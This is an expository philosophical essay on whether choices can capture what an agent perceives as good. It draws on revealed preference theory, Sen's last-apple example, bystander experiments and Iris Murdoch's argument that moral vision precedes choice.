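# Whether choices can capture what an agent perceives as good

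## Seeing, wanting and choosing: the question and its terms

A choice-based theory of value holds that agents' choices, or the preferences behind them, are the source of value, represent it or are sufficient evidence of it. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well when the person living it gets what she prefers, and others hold that moral values bind a person only because she has chosen them. Economists infer how people rank goods from what they buy. Computer scientists infer a person's goals from recorded behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), or fit a model to people's comparisons between pairs of outputs (preference learning).

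The classic objection concerns what happens before the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, the British philosopher and novelist (1919–1999) held that the will chooses out of a psyche already formed by attitudes, attachments, perceptions and habits of attention. If much of a person's evaluative life lies in how things strike her before she decides, a list of her decisions may leave it out.

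### From noticing to acting

Cooper and Lawson-Frost (2021), in *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision*, describe a woman who stops to speak to a homeless person whom most people walk past. They write that those who walk past "aren't deciding not to stop"; the possibility never occurs to them. A small change to the example shows the difficulty for choice-based theories. Suppose two commuters, Nora and Carl, both walk past a man slumped at a station. Nora never registers him as someone in need, while Carl sees that he needs help and does not care.

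An observer would record that Carl and Nora each could have stopped but walked on. This is a choice record, the data about what was available and what the agent took. It depends on an option set, the list of alternatives. The observer's list has two entries, stopping and walking on. Carl's own list has the same two, but Nora's has only walking on, if she has a list at all.

An agent's response to the man on the floor can vary at five points. She notices some features of the scene and some of the available options, and misses others. She applies concepts to what she notices, seeing the man as ill, drunk or in the way. She has beliefs, for instance that the station staff have already called an ambulance. She wants some things more than others. Then she chooses. The notebook has the same entry for three commuters who walk on for different reasons: one takes the man for a drunk, one thinks help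 is coming, and one badly wants to stop but has a child waiting at a nursery that closes at six.

"Attention" can mean two things at the noticing stage. In models of choice, an agent attends to the options or features it takes into account. Murdoch meant something more demanding, a patient effort to see a thing or a person justly. Carl has attended to the man in the modeller's sense, but hardly at all in Murdoch's.

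The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed a similar sequence for bystanders. As summarized in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for acting, decide what to do, and carry it out. The sequence has no separate step for caring about the victim, and taking responsibility takes roughly the place of wanting in the list above.

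A well-known experiment included people rather like Nora. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent students from Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to a neighbouring building to record a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning. An assistant had told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help. The rate was 63% among those with time to spare and 10% among those told they were late. Some students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

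The man in the doorway, who was working with the experimenters, scored each student from 0 to 5. A student got a 0 for failing to notice that he might be in need, and a 1 for noticing but offering nothing. Nora would get a 0 and Carl a 1. Behaviour did not always distinguish the two scores, so Darley and Batson sometimes had to rely on a questionnaire that the students filled in afterwards. They asked ten judges to rank the categories by how much help each showed, and nine of the ten put a 1 above a 0. Neither score involves any help, so the judges were presumably ranking something other than behaviour.

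In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help. Many had apparently not realized this while they were near him. Some said they never saw the alley as a place where they had anything to decide. Others seem to have decided not to stop, and they looked aroused and anxious after the encounter. Darley and Batson attributed this to conflict, because the students were hurrying to help an experimenter who depended on them. Several students therefore resemble Nora, and none clearly resembles Carl. The study also suggests a third case that the two commuters don't cover, a person who sees the need, cares about it and walks on for someone else's sake. The evidence for these distinctions is weaker than the evidence about hurry, because it comes from a small group's recollections and it is more comfortable to report not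 having taken in the man's need than to report having left him there.

People often fail to notice events near them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Chabris and colleagues in which participants ran behind a researcher and passed three men fighting beside the path. Among participants counting how often the researcher touched their own head, 35% noticed the fight at night and 56% in daylight. Among those with nothing to count, 72% noticed it in daylight.

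Noticing may also come in degrees. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 25,000 people in which something unexpected could appear on the screen while they were judging something else. In one experiment, 28.6% said that they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told that there had been an extra red line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This is a group result, so it does not show that any particular person partly saw the line, and a red line is very different from a man in distress. It is still a reason not to assume that "never registered him" means Nora perceived nothing of him. She may have taken in his coat, posture and closed eyes without recognising that he needed help.

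The stages also do not run strictly in one direction. The seminarians' hurry came from a commitment they had already made, and it changed what they took in, so past choices and present wants also affect seeing. Some philosophers would go further and deny that seeing and wanting are always separate. John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as having a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and treats her awareness of the requirement as her reason for acting. If he is right, Carl's failure may be partly a failure to see.

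### Preference, utility and reward

Discussions of how choices relate to values rely mainly on three technical terms. One is preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. "Subjective" means only that the ranking belongs to an agent. "Comparative" distinguishes preference from terms like "good" or "desired", which evaluate one thing at a time.

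*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes two competing views of what the ranking is. Behaviourists hold that the preferences and beliefs in social science are only constructs that re-describe what people do. Mentalists hold that they are real phenomena that explain what people do, much as electrons are real for a physicist who cannot see them. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. For a behaviourist, "Carl prefers walking on" summarises Carl's conduct, while for a mentalist it names a state of mind that, together with his beliefs, produces that conduct. A revealed preference is one that an observer ascribes from choices alone, so Nora and Carl have the same revealed preference.

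A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters. If Carl would rather keep walking than stop, we can represent his preference with 2 and 1, or with 900 and −4. Utility in this sense is not pleasure or anything else Carl is trying to accumulate. An agent has such a function only if she can compare any two options (completeness) and, whenever A is at least as good as B for her and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C (transitivity). For the numbers to also show how much more she prefers one option to another, we need further assumptions, usually about how she would choose between lotteries.

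A reward function does a related job for tasks that unfold in steps. It assigns numbers to states or actions, and the modeller treats the agent as pursuing the largest total over time. In an invented scoring for the station, each minute subtracts 1 point, catching the train adds 20, and getting the man help adds h. Walking on takes three minutes and catches the train, for a total of 17. Stopping takes eight minutes and misses it, for a total of h − 8. A commuter who adds this up correctly stops only if h is greater than 25. An observer who watches Nora and Carl walk on, and assumes that both did the sum, concludes that h is at most 25 for each of them. This is true of Carl, whose h is about zero. Nora's h might be 40, but she never did the sum because she wasn't considering the man. The observer's mistake is in the decision model, the assumed rule that turns an agent's values and beliefs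 into behaviour.

### Three claims about choice and value

People who defend or attack choice-based theories often run together claims that can stand or fall separately.

The constitutive claim is that choice, will or desire makes things valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Murdoch attributes a version of it to two philosophers she criticised, R. M. Hare of Oxford and Jean-Paul Sartre. In its account, Hare held that an agent is free to choose her moral values so long as she prescribes them for everyone, and Sartre held a similar view without that condition. Another version is preferentialism, the view that only the satisfaction of preferences has value in itself. Most defenders count only some preferences, such as those that would survive full information and clear thinking.

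The representational claim is that a preference ranking captures everything in an agent's evaluative outlook. This claim concerns only the format of that outlook and leaves open where value comes from.

The evidential claim is that an agent's choices are enough for an observer to recover that outlook.

If the constitutive claim is false, goodness does not depend on anyone's will. If a kind person also tracks goodness reliably, as McDowell supposes, her choices are very good evidence of it. Somebody who watches her for long enough can learn from them what situations call for, just as one can learn about the weather from a neighbour who always knows when to take an umbrella.

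Choices can still be informative if the representational claim fails. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest, Erna, politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there is also an orange. No single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but an observer learns more about Erna from the two together than from either alone. A single ranking can fit if "the last apple" counts as a different option from "an apple", but then the observer has to know how Erna sees the fruit basket before he can write down her options. The constitutive claim can also hold when the representational claim fails. Someone who can neither rank the loss of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda nor call them equal has a gap in her ranking, and a follower of Sartre may say that she creates the missing value when she chooses.

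The cases of Nora and Carl count against the evidential claim, but a preferentialist can accept this without changing their view of what value is. If preferences are states of mind, some of them will not show up in a given record of choices. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, people have preferences about which lottery prize they win, even though they can't choose the prize.

How serious a problem the commuters pose for the evidential claim depends on what counts as data. One morning's record cannot distinguish Nora from Carl, but a longer one might, since Nora would turn back if a stranger pointed the man out, while Carl would shrug. A defender can therefore appeal to the choices an agent would make across all possible circumstances, although no observer will ever see most of them. Or the defender can count answers to questions as choices, since speaking is behaviour, and treat Darley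 and Batson's questionnaire as more choice data. The claim then loses most of its interest, because the defender has accepted the critic's point that one has to ask people what they saw.

Strict behaviourism is the one position on which the claims are harder to separate. If a preference only re-describes behaviour, a complete record of behaviour must settle what someone prefers, which secures the evidential claim for preferences. But then any difference between Nora and Carl that never affects behaviour is not a difference in preference. If it is still a difference in evaluative outlook, the ranking has missed it. This puts the representational claim at risk, unless the behaviourist is willing to deny that any such difference in outlook exists.

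### What "perceives as good" can mean

An agent perceives something as good when, before any decision, it strikes her as worth choosing, helping or loving. Philosophers disagree about what kind of event this is, and they hold at least three views.

One reading takes the word "perceives" literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out the thesis that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs directly, without inference. On this view, someone who comes home and sees a stranger hurting an old man for fun can see that it is wrong, much as she might see that there is a cat on the mat. Critics object that wrongness has no visual appearance and that moral properties cannot cause experiences as cats do. Defenders answer the causal objection by comparing moral properties with colours. We see that a chair is brown, they argue, even if some other property of the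 chair acts on the eye. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, also argues that moral perception can be causal in the way genuine perception must be.

On a more modest reading, perceiving something as good means interpreting what everyone can see through particular concepts. Cooper and Lawson-Frost give the case of Beth, who learns how farmers keep pigs and then sees the pork on her plate as an animal that had a short and painful life. The meat need not look any different to her. Many of the concepts involved are thick concepts, such as cruel, rude or generous, which both describe and evaluate. Darley and Batson designed the victim in their experiment to be ambiguous in this way, shabby and perhaps ill, drunk or dangerous.

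On the third reading, to perceive helping as good is just to believe that helping would be good, which requires no perception. "See" here has the same sense as in "I see your point".

Whether Carl perceives helping as good depends on the reading. He believes that the man needs help, and he may even believe that helping would be good. On the belief reading, then, he could perceive helping as good and still not care. If perceiving it as good requires the man's need to strike Carl as a call on him, he does not perceive it that way. For Nora, the result is the same on all three readings, at least for the few seconds when she walks past.

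An appearance of good does not guarantee actual good on any of these readings. *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* points out that words like "seeing" and "attention" only sometimes imply success. If "she saw that he was ill" is true, he was ill, but "she saw him as ill" can be true even if he was well. "Perceives as good" is best taken in the second, neutral way. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a father hugging his child, which looks good until the onlooker learns that the father has a record of incest. Accounts differ on whether the hug still looks good to the onlooker, who no longer trusts the appearance, or whether the knowledge changes how it looks. In a case that Cooper and Lawson-Frost use, Othello believes he has made the painful discovery that his wife is unfaithful, when she has been faithful. They also describe a boss who says all the right things about equality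 but still finds women's small mistakes more glaring than men's. His factual beliefs may all be true, but some facts stand out to him more than they should, perhaps without his realizing it.

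## How economists derive preferences from choices

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without the concept of utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, quotes his wish for a theory of behaviour free of any trace of that concept. In 1949 the economist Ian Little hoped to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour. It is disputed how far this ambition drove the technical work, but economists and philosophers have argued about it ever since under the name of revealed preference theory.

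Samuelson replaced utility with a condition on purchases that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who takes x when y is available never takes y when x is available. For a shopper with a budget, "available" means affordable.

Suppose Lena spends £10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs £2 a packet and tea £1, and she buys four packets of coffee and two of tea. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two packets of coffee and four of tea. Each basket costs £10 in the week she buys it and would have cost £8 in the other week. She could therefore afford either basket in both weeks, but she chose the coffee-heavy one in the first and the tea-heavy one in the second, which breaks the weak axiom. Perhaps she had a guest in the second week who drinks only tea. An economist who applies the axiom has to assume that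 her tastes did not change and that a packet of tea is the same good in both weeks.

### From consistent choices to numbers

The link between consistency and a ranking is easiest to see with three options and no prices. Lena and her colleague Omar can travel to work by train, bus or bicycle, but on some days one of these is unavailable. The options that an observer lists for a given day are the menu. Four possible menus have more than one option.

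| Menu | Lena takes | Omar takes |
|---|---|---|
| train, bus | train | train |
| bus, bicycle | bus | bus |
| train, bicycle | train | bicycle |
| train, bus, bicycle | train | ? |

Lena obeys the weak axiom, and her choices rank the train first, the bus second and the bicycle last. Omar chose the train over the bus, the bus over the bicycle and the bicycle over the train, so his choices form a circle. He hasn't broken the axiom yet, because each pair has come up only once, but he will break it whatever he chooses when all three are available. If he takes the train, he will have chosen the train with the bicycle available and the bicycle with the train available. Taking the bus would conflict in the same way with his choice of the train over the bus, and taking the bicycle would conflict with his choice of the bus over the bicycle. Anyone who obeys the axiom on all four menus must therefore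 have transitive pairwise choices, meaning choices that don't form a circle.

One pick from each menu gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records. Only six obey the axiom, one for each way of ranking the three options. The axiom therefore rules out 18 records, but a traveller who picked at random would still obey it a quarter of the time, so obeying it once on three options is weak evidence of a settled ranking.

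Economists can construct a utility function by giving each option a point for every option it beats in a pair. The train gets 2, the bus 1 and the bicycle 0, and on every menu Lena takes the option with the highest number. In this sense she maximizes utility, even if she has taken the train out of habit for years and never compares the options. The numbers are useful mainly for predicting choices that nobody has observed yet. An economist who had seen only the first two rows of the table, and assumed that Lena is consistent, could predict the third.

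Only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning 2 to the train and 1 to the bus does not mean that the train is twice as good for Lena. We also cannot compare her numbers with Omar's to find out which of them likes trains more. Lena may even hate the train and take it because her employer pays for the ticket.

Shops never offer a customer every small menu, so shopping data can contain circles of preference that the weak axiom alone doesn't exclude. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that forbids circles of any length. Economists had started this work to get rid of utility, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

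### Pattern or state of mind

The mathematics leaves open what "Lena prefers the train" means. A behaviourist takes it to describe the pattern in the table, and a mentalist a state of mind that helps to produce that pattern. In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical form of behaviourism called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List summarise this position as the view that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

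Dietrich and List reply that other sciences don't work like this. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Scientists also keep finding ways to observe what their predecessors could only postulate, so no discipline has reason to permanently limit what counts as evidence. In economics, John Harsanyi had already pointed in 1955 to the satisfaction or dissatisfaction that people express, in words or otherwise, as a second source of evidence about utility besides choices. This doesn't commit mentalists to brain science, since Dietrich and List also think economists shouldn't replace talk of minds with talk of neurons.

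They also distinguish a claim about evidence from a claim about what exists. An economist may work only with choice data, because sales records are cheaper than brain scans, and still think that the data are traces of something in people's heads. She is a behaviourist only if she claims that there is nothing further to find. The archaeological comparison is a good argument against that claim as a general principle of science. It is less clear that it shows what the word "preference" refers to in a given economic model, since the modeller may only want a compact summary of sales.

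Behaviourists have a harder time using preferences to explain choices. If "Lena prefers the train" only describes what she takes, then "she took the train because she prefers it" comes close to saying that she took the train because she takes the train. Some defenders of behaviourism answer that the circumstances explain her choice, such as the train running that day, and that the preference only records how she responds to such circumstances.

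Critics of the behavioural reading reply that a claim about preference usually commits the speaker to more than a record of observed choices. Suppose an economist watches Omar only in winter, when he always takes the bus rather than the bicycle. "Omar ranks the bus above the bicycle" is accurate as a description of those choices, but if he would cycle in June, it is false as a claim about whatever in Omar produces his choices. A mentalist, who means it in the second way, can therefore be wrong even when her claim fits everything the economist saw. If she is right, her claim helps explain why Omar chose as he did. A behaviourist can also go beyond the observed choices by making claims about what Omar would choose in June, but she is then describing a disposition that depends on what he would believe about the weather.

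### Why choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that economists don't and can't define preferences by choices, although some claim to. In his view, the preferences they use are subjective states, which determine choices only together with beliefs.

Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates the argument with an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain her purchase, we need both her preference for larger returns and her belief about which stock will return more. Someone else might buy the same stock expecting it to do badly, because he wants to support the company. If we are free to choose the beliefs, any set of choices fits any set of preferences. Textbook models of shopping avoid this difficulty by assuming that consumers know everything relevant about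 the goods. Models of limited attention drop part of that assumption by allowing for choosers who overlook some options.

A revealed preference theorist could take an agent's beliefs as known and then infer preferences from choices. Hausman accepts this in a passage from 2000 that Berneman quotes, but he thinks it doesn't help the theorist. Everyone already agrees that choices reveal preferences once beliefs are fixed, and this doesn't support the claim that choice defines preference.

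Berneman thinks that Hausman concedes too much here. In his example, an investor wants the larger return and believes that a soybean fund will do better than a mutual fund with the same risk. She buys the mutual fund anyway, because she makes a mistake or an emotion takes over at the last moment. An observer who knew her belief would wrongly conclude that she prefers smaller returns. If the purchase is taken to show what she really believed, then nobody can know her beliefs before she acts, and economists can no longer take them as given. Something has to connect desires and beliefs to actions, and that connection can fail. The example weakens the inference from a single purchase more than the inference from many, since an economist can treat occasional slips as noise, but not an emotion that interferes every time.

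Games cause a different problem for defining preferences in terms of choice. A seller names a price, and a buyer accepts or refuses. The seller would rather sell at £50 than be refused, and her choice of price depends on this. But she never chooses between those two outcomes, because the buyer does. If preferences are patterns in her choices, she has no preference between a sale and a refusal, so the modeller can't write down the game.

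### The last apple

Even a fully informed chooser who makes no mistakes can break the weak axiom for good reasons. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known example, a version of the polite guest from the previous section. When the fruit basket reaches the guest, only one apple is left, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

Write x for taking nothing, y for taking a particular apple and z for taking the other apple, and write C(S) for what the guest picks from the menu S. Then:

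C({x, y}) = x

C({x, y, z}) = y

The guest chose y when x was available and x when y was available, so he violates the weak axiom. He also violates a more basic condition, Sen's property α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. In symbols, if S is a subset of T, a is in S and C(T) = a, then C(S) = a. Someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick it when the orange is removed. Baccelli calls this the weakest of the classical conditions on choice and finds it hard to resist. The guest violates it because he picks y from the three options but rejects it when z is removed.

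Yet nothing is wrong with his choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". An observer can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Baccelli supports this with a thought experiment in which the polite guest has a twin. The twin has the same beliefs and makes the same choices from the same baskets, but doesn't care about manners. The polite guest's choices make sense, but his twin's don't, because the second apple should have made no difference to whether the twin found the first worth taking. No one could distinguish the two by looking at what they took. Nora and Carl, the two commuters who walked past the man at the station, differed in what they noticed, whereas the twins can see the same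 basket, know the same facts about it, and differ only in what matters to them.

Sen's other examples are less clear. In one, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines if she offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about her from the extra option. Baccelli objects that this pattern depends on the order of the offers. If the man gets the offer with cocaine first, he will presumably turn down a later invitation to plain tea too, since he now knows whom he would be drinking it with. Once he has learned what he can from all the menus, he no longer violates the condition. The apple case is more robust, because the guest learns nothing about apples or his host from the number in the basket.

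### Redescribing the options

As with Erna in the previous section, the obvious fix is to count taking the last apple as a different option from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. The guest ranks taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. We can assign these options utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and he maximizes utility again.

In the apple case, redescribing the options also makes the choices impossible to test for consistency. The two menus now have only "nothing" in common, and he took an apple from one of them, so neither the weak axiom nor property α applies to the pair. Baccelli discusses a better case, a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If we identify the slices by size in grams, he violates property α repeatedly, since adding a bigger slice always changes his choice. If we identify them by rank,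 he takes the same option from every plate. This description applies across all the menus, and he could still fail the test, for instance by taking the largest slice at the next party.

Redescribing options can go too far. If "the train when there is also a bus" counts as a different option from "the train when there is no bus", Omar's choices satisfy the weak axiom too, whatever he takes on the day with all three. If we redescribe every option by its menu, no option ever appears twice, so all 24 possible records pass and the weak axiom excludes nothing. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that a theory of rational choice therefore needs a prior judgement about which differences between options matter, in order to decide which redescriptions to allow.

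Most of us make this judgement about the apple without noticing. We accept "the last apple" as a different option because we know about manners, but we would not accept "an apple on a Tuesday" unless we learned that the guest fasts on Tuesdays. An economist could make the judgement in two ways. She might ask which differences matter to this guest, in which case a private superstition about Tuesdays counts, or she might ask which differences it would be reasonable to care about, in which case it probably doesn't. The list of what he took doesn't include the facts about his outlook that she needs to answer either question, or the view about value that she also needs to answer the second.

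So the repair preserves the mathematics but gives up Samuelson's original aim. According to Baccelli, a strict behaviourist needs property α to hold generally because the theorems depend on it. But she can keep it only by describing options as the chooser thinks of them, which requires her to refer to the preferences she wanted to avoid.

### A defence that admits beliefs

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, tries to avoid this problem by accepting that economists need some mentalism, but only when they describe the options an agent is choosing between. The description should fit what the agent believes about each option and include any feature that affects her choices when she believes it is present. Economists can then go on treating preferences as patterns in choices, without taking a view about what motivates those choices. Thoma argues that this preserves the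 methods of revealed preference theory and the main reasons for it, including that economists can stay out of disputes about psychological processes and that the same theory can cover agents who reach decisions in very different ways.

Her proposal handles the station example well. On the observer's list of options, Nora and Carl have the same revealed preference. If we list only the options that each of them took to be open, Carl chose walking on over stopping, while Nora had nothing to choose between and so revealed no preference. That describes Nora much better, but no one could have learned it by watching her, because she and Carl behaved identically and an observer can't see which options they took to be open.

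Critics object that the rule about features relies on information about the guest's motives. The presence of another apple changes his choice because he cares about leaving something for other people, so an economist who lists the features that make a difference to his choices is listing what he cares about. Thoma replies that a host can vary the number of apples, notice that the guest's choice changes, and add "last one" to the description without knowing why it matters to the guest. This works well for apples but less well for beliefs, because a host can't vary a guest's beliefs the way he varies the number of apples. He has to infer them from behaviour, which requires assumptions about what the guest wants.

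The rule also seems too weak a test of whether someone is consistent. The twin who doesn't care about manners changes his choice when there is only one apple, so his option also becomes "taking the last apple", and he counts as just as consistent as his brother. Omar might count as consistent for the same reason. This may be harmless for an economist who only wants to predict sales, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped that consistency alone would show which choices express a coherent outlook.

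In a separate article, *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma argues against the mentalists. A person who likes coffee better than tea may still drink tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, we need options like "coffee on a morning with an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to anything so specific. They have a taste for coffee and a wish to stay calm, and what the theory calls a preference looks more like a summary of their choices than a mental state. Mentalists can reply that a preference needn't be a conscious attitude. It could be the whole arrangement of tastes, wishes and triggers that leads someone to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. This reply is reasonable, but it makes preferences much less like the wants that people can report.

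The behavioural reading of "preference" can therefore survive in a weakened form. Its defenders have to accept that an economist needs to know what the agent took the options to be, as well as what the agent physically chose. This means the data include part of the agent's own view of the situation before the economist infers any preferences.

### Acting against a preference

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticized a view he found in the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, that self-interest alone moves every economic agent. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen replied that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one. He was especially interested in what he called commitment.

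*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* emphasises that commitment differs from sympathy. Suppose three guests each leave the last apple. Ada isn't hungry. Ben is hungry, but he will enjoy watching a child at the table eat the apple more than he would enjoy eating it himself. Cleo is hungry, wants the apple and expects no pleasure from giving it up, but she thinks taking it would be wrong. Ben acts from sympathy, and an economist can still describe him as pursuing his own satisfaction, since it depends on the child's. Cleo acts from commitment. She expects her choice to leave her worse off, and in an ordinary sense of the word she acts against her preference.

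A longer record of choices would show some of these differences. With a full basket, Cleo and Ben would take an apple and Ada would not. If the child went to bed, Ben would take the last apple and Cleo might still leave it for the next guest. But suppose a fourth guest, Dev, likes being the sort of person who leaves the last apple more than he likes apples. He and Cleo could make the same choice from every basket. Each time they leave the last apple, Dev gets what he most wants and Cleo gives something up. Yet both have the same revealed preference, with "nothing" above "the last apple".

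One response is to define "preference" broadly enough to include Cleo's principle, as Hausman's conception does. If preferences and beliefs together determine what people do, then anything other than a belief that changes what Cleo does must be part of her preference, including her sense of what would be wrong. She then can't act against her preferences, so the theory applies to her without difficulty. This is enough to predict how many apples will be left after dinner.

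The problem arises when someone reads the ranking as a measure of how well things go for Cleo. Hausman himself rejects the idea that preferences are rankings by expected benefit to the person who has them. If the numbers measured satisfaction, Cleo would be better satisfied with no apple than with the last one, just as Dev is. A host who wanted to please both and had only those numbers would conclude that neither minded going without.

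## Murdoch's argument that seeing comes before choosing

Cleo and Dev, the guests who always leave the last apple, make the same choices but have different outlooks. In her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, which The Yale Review published in March 1964, Iris Murdoch described one person whose outlook changes while her conduct stays the same. She used the case to argue that choosing is mostly over before anyone makes an explicit choice.

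Murdoch had started this line of thought in 1956 with "Vision and Choice in Morality", a reply to the philosopher R. W. Hepburn at a symposium in Aberystwyth. Gomes (2022), in *Iris Murdoch: Moral Vision*, explains that she welcomed Hepburn's interest in how people understand their lives, but objected that he treated understanding as only a preliminary to choice. Banicki (2023) adds that she wanted ethical theory to describe the differences between people's moral lives, without looking for a single form behind them.

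Widdows (2023) quotes Murdoch's view that when we want to know what somebody is like, we look beyond their separate actions to their "total vision of life". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought this vision shows in how people speak or stay silent, what they admire and what they find funny. An observer could write much of this down, but it doesn't fit naturally into a record of choices. Someone who laughs at a cruel joke, for example, hasn't usually picked laughter from a list of alternatives.

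### Morality as a visit to a shop

Murdoch's 1964 essay begins with a dispute about the word "good". Early in the twentieth century, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness was a real feature of the world, which people could come to know in something like the way they see that a thing is beautiful. His successors replied that the word doesn't name any such feature. As Murdoch describes their view, "good" is a movable label that people attach to things by an act of will. She sided with Moore on almost every point.

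R. M. Hare, for example, treated moral statements as prescriptions, which tell people what to do. On his account, someone who calls a remark rude describes it and adds her own evaluation. Jean-Paul Sartre also left values to the individual, and thought we feel anguish when we recognise that our choices are entirely up to us. But Murdoch's main target was the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, because his book *Thought and Action* (1959) spelled out a psychology that she thought the others took for granted. Hampshire argued that an act has to make a recognisable change in the world. He accepted that silent thoughts are real, but compared them to shadows because we can describe them only by way of speech and action. He also separated thinking, which follows its own rules, from the will, and identified himself with the will.

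In the view Murdoch found in these philosophers, the facts are neutral and open to anyone who looks, and value enters only when someone chooses. A lecture in the Gifford Archives compares this to an operations room where officers stick flags on a wall map. Each officer can put his flags where he likes, and no one can fault him as long as he is consistent.

Murdoch's own comparison was a visit to a shop. The customer, free and fully responsible for what he does, inspects the goods objectively and picks something. The better he is at telling products apart, the more he has to choose from, but nothing about the products determines which one he should want. His thoughts don't count as part of his moral life, because morality concerns only what he does in public. Samuel, in *Thin as a Needle, Quick as a Flash*, notes that the image also fits the rational agent of popular economic discourse. It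 resembles the way economists described Lena's journeys to work, in which her options were complete before she chose and the only test was whether she chose consistently among them.

Murdoch thought this picture was right about some cases. When people pay a bill or keep a simple promise, they act for ordinary public reasons, and it makes little difference who they are. She complained that some philosophers had studied only cases like these.

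### The mother-in-law

In Murdoch's example, a mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. M thinks D is good-hearted but unpolished, pert, too familiar, brusque, sometimes rude, and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and the way she dresses, and feels that her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D throughout and never lets her opinion show.

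M could go on thinking that her poor son has married a silly, vulgar girl. Instead, she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, may be prejudiced and snobbish, and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. She thinks carefully about D and gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile.

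Murdoch stipulates that M's outward behaviour was faultless from the beginning and does not change. To make sure of this, she suggests imagining that the young couple have emigrated or that D is now dead. D can't then have improved, and M can't have started treating her better, so whatever has happened has happened in M's mind.

### The argument in steps

Murdoch does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

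1. M comes to see D differently, although neither D nor M's conduct has changed.
2. M brought this about herself. She questioned her motives, resisted the temptation to enjoy caricatures of D, and tried to be fair. She has therefore been active.
3. We approve of what she did, and we would disapprove if she had spent the same years nursing her grievance. Her inner activity is therefore open to moral assessment.
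4. So a person's moral activity includes more than her outward acts and the decisions that lead to them.
5. People look at and interpret each other all the time, well or badly, and this gradually shapes what they notice and what they want.
6. A person can choose only among the options she sees, and what she sees sometimes almost compels her to act.
7. By the time she faces an explicit choice, most of the choosing is already over.

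Step 2 contradicts Hampshire, who held that a process of thought cannot be continuous if voluntary switches of attention interrupt it. M's decision to look again is such a switch, yet it does not seem to disrupt her thinking. Samuel argues that this commitment is what makes her reflections acts, rather than changes that merely happen to her outlook.

The example supports the first four steps much better than the last three. Murdoch took every later choice out of the story so that nobody could say M's thoughts matter only because of what they lead to, so the story can't show that attention settles choices. It even counts slightly against this, because M treated D beautifully out of good manners while seeing her as vulgar. Murdoch accepts that people sometimes act by rule and ignore how they see things. She thinks the will cannot run very far ahead of knowledge, but M's seems to have done so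 for some time.

Support for the last three steps has to come from elsewhere. Darley and Batson's seminarians, some of whom hurried past without realising they had a decision to make, are good evidence for step 6. Murdoch herself appeals to what difficult choices feel like. People often have a sense of emptiness at such moments, as though none of their reasons determined what they should do. Existentialists took this as an experience of freedom. Murdoch thinks the moment looks empty because the existentialists have ignored all the looking and interpreting that came before it. She explains the accompanying dread as people's fright at sensing how strong their formed personality is and how little of it they control. This is plausible, although it is hard to see how anyone could test it against the existentialist explanation.

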